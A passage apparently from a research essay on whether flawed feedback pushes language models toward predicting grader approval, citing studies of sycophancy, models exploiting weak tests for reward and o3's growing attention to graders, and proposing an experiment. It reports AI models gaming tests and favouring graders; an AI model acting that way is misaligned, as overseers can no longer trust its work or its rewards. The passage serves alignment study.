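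In most of the observations above, the two policies earned unequal rewards. The raters in Sharma's study preferred some convincing falsehoods, thumbs-up feedback sometimes rewarded agreement, and Wen's coding model earned full reward for faulty programs that passed two easy tests. Højmark and colleagues also measured the effect of rewarding cheating. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on one feature of coding style was 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points in a version trained to exploit its tests. In another open model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the gap from 2 to 15 points. These results are strong reasons to expect flawed feedback to push models toward approval prediction, but they are not evidence about its description length.

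The o3 training run comes closer to the case Christiano had in mind. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful cheating remained very rare in the training tasks over the period they studied. As far as OpenAI could detect, the graders therefore seldom rewarded anything the developers would clearly have rejected, yet the model's attention to the graders increased. We would expect this if a policy aimed at the grader is easy for a capable model to learn.

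But the two policies may not have earned equal rewards even there. A coding task often leaves it unclear which cases the program must handle, and a model that guesses what the hidden tests check will pass more of them without cheating. Claude Fable 5's reward dropped when Anthropic weakened the model's representation of the grader, which suggests that such knowledge can raise reward in training. To remove this advantage, researchers could train a model on tasks that state everything that counts toward the grade, with a grader that never makes a mistake, and measure the gap before and after training. If the model still became more inclined to side with the grader, higher reward could not be the explanation.
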